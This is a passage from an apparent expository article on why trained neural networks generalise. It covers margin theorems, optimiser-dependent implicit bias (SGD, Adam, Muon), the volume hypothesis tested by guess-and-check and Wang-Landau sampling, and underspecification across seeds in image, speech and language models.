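| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The validation loss more than doubled while the error fell. The theorem predicts this pattern for linear models. As the weights grow, the model assigns higher probabilities to all its answers, including the wrong ones, so the remaining mistakes add more to the loss. Stopping training when the validation loss began to rise would have missed most of the improvement in error. The network is not linear, so the experiment is analogous to the case the theorem covers but does not test the theorem.

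A large margin helps because new inputs can differ a little from the training inputs without crossing the cut. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that standard bounds turn a large margin into a guarantee about errors on new data. The guarantee weakens as the margin shrinks, and even a dataset with random labels can be separable.

If the data are not separable, the loss can be bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, as *A Model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification* (2019) describes. Gradient descent then converges to that point and does not select among several solutions.

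Researchers only partly know how far the theorem extends to deep networks. Soudry and colleagues extend it to classification with several classes, and to one layer of a ReLU network if the other layers stay constant and the neurons eventually stop switching on and off. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) reports the same limit for deep networks that have no ReLU or similar operation and so compute linear functions. Gronich and Vardi (2026) describe later extensions in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*. These cover *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a power of that number. The weights of these networks tend to a direction that meets the first-order conditions for the largest margin but may not have the largest margin, just as level ground may not be the top of a hill.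 Soudry and colleagues add that the margin in a deep network concerns the length of the weights, and that in general nobody knows which functions this favours.

### Other optimisers

An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Adam has long been the usual choice for large language models, few of which are trained with plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones.

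In the two-weight example, the gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁. Adam's division removes this difference, so both weights grow at the same rate. Adam therefore moves in the direction (1, 1), while gradient descent moves in the direction (1, 2). Both resulting models label the training example correctly, but they label the new input (3, −2) differently. The gradient descent model gives it a negative score, which means "no", and the Adam model gives it a positive score, which means "yes".

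*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for linear models in general, Adam also tends to a largest margin, but with the weights measured by their largest single entry instead of their total length. The proof leaves out a small constant that real implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Gronich and Vardi explain that with this constant included, Adam behaves like gradient descent once the gradients are small enough, which in practice usually takes longer than anyone trains. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) finds that with small batches, the direction Adam approaches depends on the dataset.

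Muon, a newer optimiser that has spread quickly in language-model training, works on whole matrices of weights. A matrix of gradients is usually strong in a few directions and weak in others, and Muon makes them all equally strong. On separable data, its idealised form tends to the largest margin, measured in yet another way. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that the practical version instead tends to the same limit as gradient descent. It approximates the equalising step in five rounds and divides the gradient by its size plus a constant of 10^−7. When the gradient's size falls far below that constant, the formula reduces to a multiple of the gradient. Ordinary training stops long before gradients are that small, so this theorem, like the one for Adam with its constant, may have little bearing on networks in use.

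Gronich and Vardi extend the idealised results to smooth homogeneous networks and find in experiments that the kind of margin a network maximises depends on its optimiser. They assume in their proofs that the direction of the weights converges and that the step size shrinks over time.

In experiments, networks trained with different optimizers differ well before any such limit. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, used points in two classes, one with a single cluster on the left and the other with two clusters on the right, above and below. A small ReLU network trained with gradient descent separated the classes with a straight line, using only the horizontal position. With Adam, it learned a bent line that used both coordinates and came closer to the best possible boundary. Adam also did better than SGD on six benchmark datasets with *spurious features*, which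 predict the label in the training set but not elsewhere. The background in photographs of birds is one example.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that SGD's preference for simple solutions is a handicap with some misleading features but not with others. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that gave away the label, and tested the networks on digits without it. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than the Muon optimizer, and when it was bright, Muon did better. They argue that SGD learns features one after another, starting with the strongest, while Muon learns them all together, so SGD does well if the strongest feature is the right one. Peak accuracy is a generous measure, because finding the peak requires test images without the pixel, and a practitioner whose data had a spurious feature would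 lack the equivalent images.

A second task had one simple solution and many complicated ones. Seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in their own way, and seven output channels each had to produce the matching pattern. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairings. SGD found a shared representation that also worked for the other 35, while a simplified Muon fit the 14 perfectly but failed on the rest. These networks had no nonlinear operations such as ReLU, but a small transformer showed a similar difference between SGD and full Muon.

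Pascanu and colleagues conclude more broadly from such differences that a network's design limits which functions it can compute, and the optimiser further limits which of them training can reach. They propose designing optimisers to produce particular kinds of solution, even if training is slower. In one experiment, networks learned pairs of MNIST digits in sequence, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. A network trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, while one trained with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changes in different weights interact, kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

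The demonstration used very small networks, and the effect may not carry over to other optimisers or network sizes. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in the later training of language models, including some with 1.2 billion weights. Muon spread its changes over more directions in weight space, but this did not systematically increase forgetting.

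Different optimisers can also select different functions with similar test losses. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports this for financial time series, where the data contain little signal and the optimisers' test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists an open problem: why Adam and Muon beat SGD at training large language models. The paper also discusses evidence that large models tend to develop similar internal representations even when they start from different random weights, and sometimes when their designs, data or objectives differ. If this also holds across optimisers, the differences found in small networks may overstate how much the search contributes in large ones.

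## Whether the network's design or the search picks the good model

A network's design makes some functions far more common than others, and gradient descent tends toward some fitting models rather than others. Either could be the main reason trained networks do well on new images. According to the *volume hypothesis*, the design matters most, because weight settings that generalise take up most of the volume of those that fit the training set. Almost any method that finds a fitting model will then find a good one. The rival explanation is that good fitting models may be rare, but SGD has an *implicit bias* toward them, much as it tends toward the largest margin in linear models.

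Guess and check can distinguish between these explanations because it keeps every random draw that fits, so its average test accuracy is the average over all fitting weight settings. The networks it finds should be about as accurate as those from SGD if the volume hypothesis is right, and clearly less accurate if SGD's bias is responsible.

The single neuron that outputs yes when w₁p + w₂q is above zero can show both effects. If the only training example is (1,0), labeled yes, guess and check keeps any neuron with a positive w₁, and three quarters of the neurons it keeps also output yes for (1,1). Gradient descent changes only w₁, because the second pixel of the example is 0. If training continues long enough, w₁ outgrows w₂ from any starting point, and the neuron always outputs yes for (1,1). If training stops as soon as the neuron fits the example, only five eighths of the trained neurons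 output yes for (1,1). Half of the starting points already fit, and three quarters of those give a yes. The other half stop with w₁ barely above zero, where the sign of w₂ decides the answer. The search can therefore raise or lower the share of neurons that output yes, depending on when it stops.

### Guess and check against SGD

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) argued for the volume hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* by replacing SGD with methods that use no gradients. These included guess and check, which draws weights uniformly at random, and Pattern Search, which tries changes to the weights and uses only the resulting loss. The methods are practical only with very small training sets, where they reached about the same test accuracy as SGD. Models that fit the training data but generalized badly did exist. In a toy example, training with a poisoned loss produced networks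 that fitted 11 training examples and failed on five test examples, but ordinary SGD found none.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and found that the two methods had tied because of how the starting weights were drawn. They trained a small convolutional network, LeNet, on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7, and collected 2,000 networks that fit the images from each method. When they drew the weights evenly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. When they used a standard recipe that makes starting weights smaller in layers with more inputs, SGD rose to 96.3%, while guess and check stayed about the same.

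Large starting weights make SGD perform worse because they produce large output scores. Once every training image is on the right side of the boundary, the loss and its gradient are already close to zero, so SGD almost stops while the boundary is still close to some of the training images. The same happens with the single neuron. If the starting weights are large, w₁ has to increase a lot before it exceeds w₂, and its gradient vanishes soon after it becomes positive. Large weights don't affect guess and check, because multiplying a layer of a ReLU network by a positive number does not change which class gets the highest score.

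Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases, to about the level of networks trained from ordinary starting points. Peleg and Hein concluded that functions as good as those SGD finds take up only a small part of the fitting volume.

This result counts against the volume hypothesis as a full explanation of what SGD achieves, but the network's design still explains much of it. Guessing between two digits would score 50%, while random networks that fit 16 training examples scored 82.8% without gradients. SGD cut the error rate from 17.2% to 3.7%.

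The test is hard to extend to larger training sets. A function drawn uniformly at random fits 16 yes/no labels once in 65,536 tries and 32 labels once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes and 30 images, the chance is one in 10^30. Random networks can have better or worse odds, but their chance of fitting also falls quickly as the training set grows. Peleg and Hein therefore stopped at 32 images and two classes.

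### Measuring volumes without guessing

Physicists have a similar problem when they want to know how many arrangements of a system have each possible energy, since random sampling almost never reaches the rare ones. The *Wang-Landau algorithm* of 2001 estimates these numbers with a random walk. For networks, the first step is to sort all weight settings into groups by training score and test score. The algorithm then estimates how large each group is:

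1. Start from any weight setting, with the same estimated size for every group.
2. Change a few weights at random and compute the scores of the new setting.
3. If the new setting's group has an estimated size no larger than the current group's, move there. If its estimated size is larger, move with a probability equal to the current group's estimate divided by the new one's.
4. Multiply the estimate for the group where the walk now stands by a factor f, which is greater than 1, and record a visit.
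5. When all groups have had nearly the same number of visits, clear the record, replace f with its square root and continue. Stop when f is almost 1.

Suppose one group contains 1,000 settings and another contains one. An ordinary random walk would spend 1,000 times as long in the large group. If the estimates are right, step 3 rejects 999 out of 1,000 moves from the small group into the large one, and the walk spends equal time in both. Equal time therefore suggests that the estimates have the right proportions. Step 4 moves the estimates toward those proportions, because each visit to a group raises its estimate and makes a return less likely.

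The method can measure the fitting volume without relying on random guesses to find networks that fit. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied it to a spiral of 20 black and 20 red points, using networks with three or four hidden layers of six or eight neurons each. The *entropy* in the title is the logarithm of a volume in weight space. At the same training loss, the average score on new points, weighted by volume, was 83% to 87%, while networks trained with Adam scored 71% to 78%. On this task, training did worse than a random choice among networks that fit equally well. The comparison is limited because Zhang considered only weights within a fixed range, and the trained networks were still improving between 2,000 and 5,000 epochs.

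Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They borrowed from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms, and used gradients to steer the walk, which makes larger networks practical. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, they used relatively large training sets, and in many of their tasks the most common networks at low training loss matched or beat carefully tuned SGD. Yang and colleagues found that the advantage was greater in narrower networks, and in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

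Sampling and training may find different kinds of network even when test accuracy is equal. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *The Grokked Illusion*, compared two small transformers that added numbers on a clock with 67 hours, one found by the random walk and the other trained with AdamW. Both had perfect test accuracy and the same total weight size. The researchers then trained both networks to memorise 500 random examples while continuing to train them on the original ones. Accuracy on unseen sums fell to about 75% for the AdamW network, compared with about 95% for the sampled one. When the new examples instead followed the same rule on a clock with 37 hours, the AdamW network kept about 97% accuracy and the sampled one nearly 100%. The researchers repeated the memorising stage ten times, but the main comparison seems to rest on one starting network of each kind, so some of the difference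 may be particular to those two.

### From 30 to 600 training images

The guessing experiments used very few examples and favoured SGD, whereas Yang and colleagues used many and favoured the volume hypothesis. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* tests whether training set size explains the disagreement. Each of the 75,958 weights in its base network is either 1 or −1, so volume is a count of weight settings, out of 2^75,958 in total. The training sets contained 30, 300 or 600 images, divided equally among ten classes. The images came from MNIST or from Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in the same format.

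Each step of the walk typically flipped three to nine weights. To keep the task manageable, the researchers considered only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a ten-point range around the most common value. They divided this region among four or six walkers with overlapping ranges, which occasionally swapped positions. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours, or nearly 27 days.

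The resulting curve gives the relative number of fitting networks at each test accuracy. It falls so steeply on both sides of its peak that guess and check, if it could be run at this size, would almost certainly end near the peak. The researchers compared the peak with networks trained by BinaryConnect, which uses the gradient to update a real number stored for each weight but runs the network with every weight set to 1 or −1. One version computed each gradient from the whole training set, and the other (SGD) used small batches. The table gives test accuracies for the base network.

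| Dataset | Training images | Random fitting networks | Whole-set gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the advantage of whole-set gradient descent over random sampling falls from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 points with 600. The researchers also tested a deeper and a wider network, making 12 comparisons between random sampling and one of the two training methods. From 30 to 300 images, the gap shrinks in all 12. From 300 to 600, it shrinks in eight and grows in four, three of which involve the deeper network. The largest increase, from 8.3 to 12.6 points, is for the deeper network trained on MNIST with whole-set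 gradient descent.

A gap in percentage points also tends to narrow as both methods approach 100%, so it helps to compare the ratio of their errors. With 30 MNIST images, randomly chosen networks that fit the training data make 1.7 times as many errors as networks trained by whole-set gradient descent. With 600 images, they make 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4, and against SGD it falls on both datasets. By this measure, the claim that more data reduces the advantage of gradients holds for most of the base network's results, but not all.

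Small batches do not seem to cause the advantage. Whole-set gradient descent matched or beat SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of network, dataset and training-set size, although many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

At 600 images, random sampling trails both training methods by 5 to 14 points. The full MNIST training set is 100 times as large, and nobody knows whether the gap would close or level off as the data grows to that size. In a linear model, gradient descent reaches the largest margin by making the weights ever larger. Binary weights can only be 1 or −1, so the search may help less in these networks than in ordinary ones. Real-valued weights could also divide the fitting volume differently. The researchers present their networks as a way to isolate the effect of volume, not as a model of large-scale training.

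The number of examples alone cannot explain the results, since random networks beat trained ones in the spiral experiment with only 40 points. Those 40 points trace a spiral in the plane fairly closely, while 30 images give a digit classifier three examples of each digit. The results may depend on how much information the examples give about the task.

### Width and depth

If the network's design is mainly what picks the good model, then the accuracy of randomly chosen networks that fit the training data should depend on the details of that design. Chiang and colleagues claimed that widening a network enlarges the share of good models. To compare networks at equal loss, they first divided each network's output by the size of its weights. Peleg and Hein objected that this measure affects wide and narrow networks differently. When they divided instead by an estimate of how steeply the output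 changes with the image, the trend reversed. Peleg and Hein therefore relied on average test accuracy, which needs no such correction.

By that measure, width hardly affected guess and check. It also didn't change the chance that a random network fits the training set. SGD improved with width and reached larger margins, so Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to the search. Extra layers consistently hurt guess and check, while SGD either got worse or stayed level, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the network's design. They do not claim depth is harmful in general, because their training sets were tiny.

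Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, studied the question mathematically in *matrix factorisation*, where a learner has partial information about a table of numbers and must work out the rest. The model estimates the table by multiplying several matrices, with or without a nonlinear operation between them. The number of matrices is the depth, and the size of the inner ones is the width. The researchers proved that guess and check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases. They believe the width result is the first proof that guess and check can do worse than gradient descent.

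A table with two rows and two columns illustrates the linear case. Suppose the first row is 1, 2 and the second starts with 3. If the rows are multiples of each other, the missing number is 6. When the table is the product of two very wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent terms, and the entries are almost independent of one another, so the three known numbers don't help predict the fourth. When the table is the product of many random matrices of a fixed size, one direction dominates and the rows are nearly multiples of each other, which favours 6. Depth therefore helps if the true table has such related rows, but not if its numbers are unrelated.

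The results for random fitting networks do not agree across settings.

| Source | Setting | More width | More depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Spiral of 40 points | Worse | Better |
| Peleg and Hein | Pairs of image classes, up to 32 images | About the same | Worse |
| Alexander and colleagues | Matrix factorisation (proof) | Worse | Better |
| *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* | Ten classes, 30 to 600 images, binary weights | Slightly better in five of six cases | Better in three cases, worse in three |

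The share of good models depends on the task and the amount of data as well as on the network. The claim that wide or deep networks satisfy the volume hypothesis in general would contradict at least one row of this table.

### How more data change the volumes

Extra examples can turn a poor majority into a small minority. Suppose that functions wrong on half of all images take up a million times as much weight space as functions wrong on 5%. A function with error rate ε fits m random examples with a chance of about (1 − ε)^m, so after m examples the ratio between the two groups is

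10^6 × (0.5 / 0.95)^m

With 10 examples, the bad functions have about 1,600 times the volume of the good ones. The two volumes are equal at about 22 examples, and with 40 the good functions have more than 100,000 times the volume of the bad ones. Adding examples would therefore take guess and check from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, without any change in the network. This also explains why guess and check can do worse than a search with a helpful bias when there are few examples.

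Fan and colleagues measured how the volume of the low-loss region around a trained network changes with the amount of training data. They moved away from the trained model in 500 random directions, recorded how far they could go before the training loss passed a limit, usually 0.1, and estimated the volume from these distances. They then repeated the measurement with training sets of different sizes, without changing the model.

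When the loss was calculated on only 60 MNIST digits, the region around a model trained on those 60 was much larger than the region around one trained on all 60,000. This may be why training on 60 digits never found the better model. As more digits were included in the loss, nearly all the regions shrank. Those around models trained on few examples shrank fastest, because those models made errors on the new images, and the better models then had the largest regions.

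The changes in volume are enormous because weight space has so many dimensions. For a plain network trained on MNIST, the greatest distance fell roughly in proportion to D^(−0.18), where D is the number of training images, so going from 60 to 60,000 images reduces it to about 28% of its original value. In a network with 100,000 weights, volume grows with the 100,000th power of distance, so this reduction makes the region about 10^55,000 times smaller.

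Fan and colleagues define the volume hypothesis slightly differently, as the claim that gradient descent tends to find large regions whether or not the models in them are good. Their MNIST and CIFAR10 results support this claim and also show that the largest region can hold poor models when data are scarce. But on the Swiss roll and clock arithmetic, training with larger datasets sometimes ended in a region that was not the largest. They suggest that many small regions of similar models may have a greater total volume than a single large one. That would make these results consistent with the hypothesis, but their method measures one region at a time and cannot add up the volumes of all the others.

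### The chance of drawing a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose asked how likely random starting weights are to already behave like a particular trained network. They call this probability the network's *local volume*. They counted two networks as behaving alike if the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between them was within 0.01 nats, or about 0.014 bits. For a language model, this divergence is the extra code length per token (a word or part of a word) from storing one network's text with the other's predictions.

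The estimate starts at the trained weights and measures the distance in a random direction at which the divergence reaches the limit. It repeats this for many directions and combines the distances into a volume. In some directions the divergence never reaches the limit, for example when a weight belongs to a pixel that is always blank, so the plain volume would be infinite. Scherlis and Belrose avoid this by weighting every point by its probability under the distribution of starting weights.

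Random directions tend to miss most of the volume. With 31 million weights, a direction in which the distance is 1% longer contributes about 10^134,000 times as much, so the few directions with exceptionally long distances dominate the total. To sample more of these, the researchers favoured directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, which they identified using the running averages of gradient size that Adam already keeps. They then corrected the estimate for this choice. The procedure is very unlikely to overestimate the volume by much, so they treat larger estimates as more accurate, but they still don't know how close the estimates are to the true values.

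For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated chance is one in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a 1 followed by 360 million zeros. That works out to about one in 400 billion for each of its 31 million weights, if the weights are treated as independent.

Such a small number is compatible with the volume hypothesis because the hypothesis compares fitting models with one another. Suppose a random network has a one in 10^1,000,000 chance of being a good fitting model and a one in 10^1,000,100 chance of being a bad fitting model. Nobody would ever find either by guessing. But if guess and check could run until it found a fitting model, the odds that the model was good would be 10^100 to 1. The estimate for Pythia is also for the behaviour of a single network, and many other networks may perform just as well while behaving differently.

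The number does show that guess and check is impractical for training a language model. Gradient descent is needed to reach a low loss at all, even if volume determines which low-loss model it reaches. Scherlis and Belrose describe similar roles for the optimiser, which lowers the loss, and the design, which makes simple functions abundant. Their account holds only if the optimiser reaches each low-loss region with a probability roughly proportional to the region's volume.

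They think the strictest version is probably false. In that version, training picks each weight setting with exactly the probability implied by its loss and the starting distribution. In a bowl-shaped region that is steeper in some directions than others, gradient descent narrows the spread of its results much faster along the steep directions, so the results do not follow the required proportions. They find it more plausible that the proportions hold between whole regions, though not within each one.

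Scherlis and Belrose's evidence is indirect. A poisoned image classifier ended with a smaller local volume than an ordinary one, as the hypothesis predicts, but its volume was larger for much of training. The order changed at around 30,000 steps, when the losses on the validation and poison images also moved sharply apart. A direct test would measure the volume of all the *starting* weights from which SGD reaches a given behaviour, since that is almost exactly the probability that training produces it. Scherlis and Belrose propose this measurement but have not carried it out.

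### What volume explains by itself

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* raises an objection to the hypothesis it tests. Whether a model generalises depends on the right answers for new inputs, which are not a property of the network or the training set. In the single-neuron example, models that output yes for (1,1) make up three quarters of the fitting volume. These models are right about that image if the target is "first pixel dark", but if the target is "only the first dark", the other quarter is right instead, although the network, the training example and all the volumes are the same. Saying that training succeeds because good models have a large volume is therefore close to saying that it succeeds because most fitting models succeed.

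Explaining the volume hypothesis requires describing the common functions without mentioning the target. Simplicity bias provides such a description, at least in small networks where researchers can measure it: the common functions tend to be simple. The hypothesis then follows for targets that are simple in the way the bias favors, and it fails for others. With random labels, for example, networks that fit the training data do no better than chance on new images, except by luck.

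*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* connects this argument to two 2024 papers, by Berchenko and by Buzaglo and colleagues, which analyse guess and check using the chance p that one guess computes the target function. On average, the target turns up within 1/p guesses, so guess and check considers only about 1/p functions before it stops. The guarantee for a finite class of functions then applies with 1/p in place of the size of the class, which gives much the same bound as weighting each function by P(f). Volume enters this calculation only through p, which is large only if the design favours the target.

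The experiments are still useful despite this objection, because they compare guess and check with SGD on the same target. Whatever the reason the target suits the network, any difference between the two methods must come from the search. That difference was 13.5 points on 16 digits with standard starting weights, and it had the opposite sign on the 40-point spiral.

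## What the training data leave undecided

In *Inner Alignment*, Harth imagines a training set in which every cat happens to be white. SGD might then produce a model that outputs yes for anything white with four legs. If none of the other images shows a white dog or a sheep, this rule gets every training label right, just as a rule for recognising cats would, so the programmer, who sees only the score, notices nothing strange.

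A model with two weights shows how training arrives at an answer for black cats. Let x₁ be 1 for a white animal and −1 for any other colour, and let x₂ be 1 for the shape of a cat and −1 for any other shape. The model outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. The training set contains white cats, (1, 1), and animals that are neither white nor cats, (−1, −1). The model labels all of them correctly whenever w₁ + w₂ is positive.

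Colour and shape always go together in these examples, so gradient descent raises both weights by the same amount at every step. The difference w₂ − w₁ therefore keeps its starting value, which is also the score for a black cat, (−1, 1). Half of all random starts lead to a model that recognises black cats, and the rest lead to one that rejects them and labels white dogs as cats. Both kinds of model score 100% on the training set and on any test set from the same source.

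Now suppose colour is more conspicuous than shape, so that x₁ is 2 or −2. Each step raises w₁ twice as much as w₂, so the score for a black cat, w₂ − 2w₁, falls every time. With enough training, every random start ends with a model that rejects black cats. For the same examples, either chance or a systematic bias in the training method can therefore decide the answer, depending on how strongly each feature shows in the input.

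### Underspecification

The standard name for this condition, in which models that score equally well in training and testing behave differently elsewhere, is *underspecification*. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020; journal version 2022), is the founding study. When a task is underspecified, a model with the intended behaviour scores as well as the others, but nothing in the procedure singles it out. They distinguish this from a conflict between the test score and the intended behaviour, where the highest-scoring model is the wrong one. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Because the marks reflect a doctor's judgement, a model that uses them scores better on the test set than one that ignores them.

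Image classifiers often rely on cues like the white fur. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a method for putting into words what a classifier responds to, using only the classifier's outputs. For the class "baseball player", the classifier relied more on general signs of outdoor sport than on anything specific to baseball, and it confused the class with others such as soccer.

The training examples leave open the model's answers for inputs like black cats, which turn up only after people start to use the model. They also leave open the answers for inputs that never turn up, such as nearly every image of static, but those answers matter only if someone constructs such an input on purpose. Finally, the examples leave open the internal workings that outputs don't reveal, since many weight settings compute the same function. In all of these cases, the result depends on chance and on *inductive bias*, which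 is whatever leads a learning method to one model that fits the examples rather than another.

Harth adds that the problem disappears if the training images perfectly represent the images the model will be used on. This is true of the average score, but the model can still fail on rare cases. If one image in 1,000 shows a black cat, a model that gets all of those wrong can still score 99.9%. Representative images also don't constrain how the network works internally.

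Even a small model can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so the early case numbers determine only this difference. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. Yet the model's equations imply that about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic and about 4.5% at the peak of the second. Fitting the early cases more precisely cannot distinguish the two. In the study's simulation, the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure.

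### Same test score, different results elsewhere

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in deep networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the *random seed*, the number from which a program derives its random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million other images, and trained it further on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and the method for setting the new weights' starting values.

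They then applied *stress tests*, which check behaviour that an ordinary test set does not cover. One used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage, and another used ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, spread | BiT, average | BiT, spread |
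|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 runs' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the results follow a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 runs would be about 11 points apart. A run's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on damaged ones. On ObjectNet, the spread was only two to five times that on ordinary images, and BiT runs that scored better on ordinary images also tended to score somewhat better on ObjectNet.

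The seeds account for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points, far more than any two runs are likely to differ. Whatever makes these networks sensitive to pixelation is common to all 50, as the preference for colour was in the second version of the cat model.

Runs with equal accuracy also disagreed about individual images. On average, two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16% of the ordinary test images. On ObjectNet they disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% of ordinary images from the same classes. Some of that increase is expected, because the networks mislabel most ObjectNet images, and two networks that are both wrong about an image can choose different wrong labels.

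Evidence from medicine supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Ten networks for detecting eye disease, trained with different seeds, varied more on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test set, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Ten networks for classifying skin conditions varied in accuracy within several skin types. Small samples could explain the variation for most of these types. For one type the variation seemed systematic, but D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory.

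Language models gave a clearer result. The researchers trained five copies of BERT, a model with 340 million weights, and then trained each copy 20 separate times to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To test for stereotypes, the researchers had the models rate how similar "a doctor is walking" is to "a man is walking" and to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between a model's ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 and had little to do with accuracy on the main task. The training examples therefore do not rule out models that rely on the stereotype, even though a model can evidently be accurate without it.

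### Speech and language models since 2025

Later studies have found the effect in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser built on a language model with two billion weights, using 460 hours of recordings from the LibriSpeech collection. They did this six times, changing only the seed. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a separate collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on LibriSpeech did worst. With a model four times as large and three seeds, the largest differences were 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

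Every run started from the same weights, so the starting point did not cause the variation. The seed affected only the order of the recordings and *dropout*, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Most of the variation remained when the researchers disabled dropout, so the order of the recordings was probably the main cause. They did not rule out small differences in how the hardware rounds its sums.

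The error rate varied more for some speakers than for others. For Black speakers in a third collection, it varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. Researchers usually report a margin of error from a single run, which reflects only the choice of test recordings. Here that margin was 1.76 points wide, so a single run would have made the error rate seem far more certain than the six runs together did.

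Separately trained language models also differ on ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using five seeds for each size. They measured how much two models differed by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions. Up to about training step 16, all models gave every token nearly the same probability. The models then became more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each token is. They became less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, and then slowly became more alike again.

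Prediction error fell throughout training, so for a time the models became more accurate and less alike. In the last stage, the larger models became similar faster, while the smallest ended about as different from each other as they began. On rare words, the models disagreed more at the end of training than at the start, which fits the idea that the outcome varies most where examples are scarce. The largest of these models is tiny by current standards, and the comparison used only 4,662 tokens of English text, so the trend with size may not continue.

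Other results are more reassuring. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), who trained most of the models in that comparison, report in *PolyPythias* that training followed a highly consistent course across seeds and sizes, apart from some outlier runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested language models for human-like cognitive biases after further training with three seeds. The scores varied moderately from seed to seed, but averaging them across seeds showed stable patterns.

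Statisticians study the same problem under other names. A *Rashomon set* is the set of all models of a given kind whose accuracy is close to the best. It is named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Models in the set can disagree about individual cases, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026, *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*). For small models such as decision trees, algorithms can compute or estimate the set. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents what it describes as the first method for approximating the set in computer vision, but the method covers only one kind of network. For most deep networks, researchers can only retrain with new seeds and see what changes. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this underestimates the range of possible models, because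 people also make arbitrary choices about the design, the optimiser and the step size.

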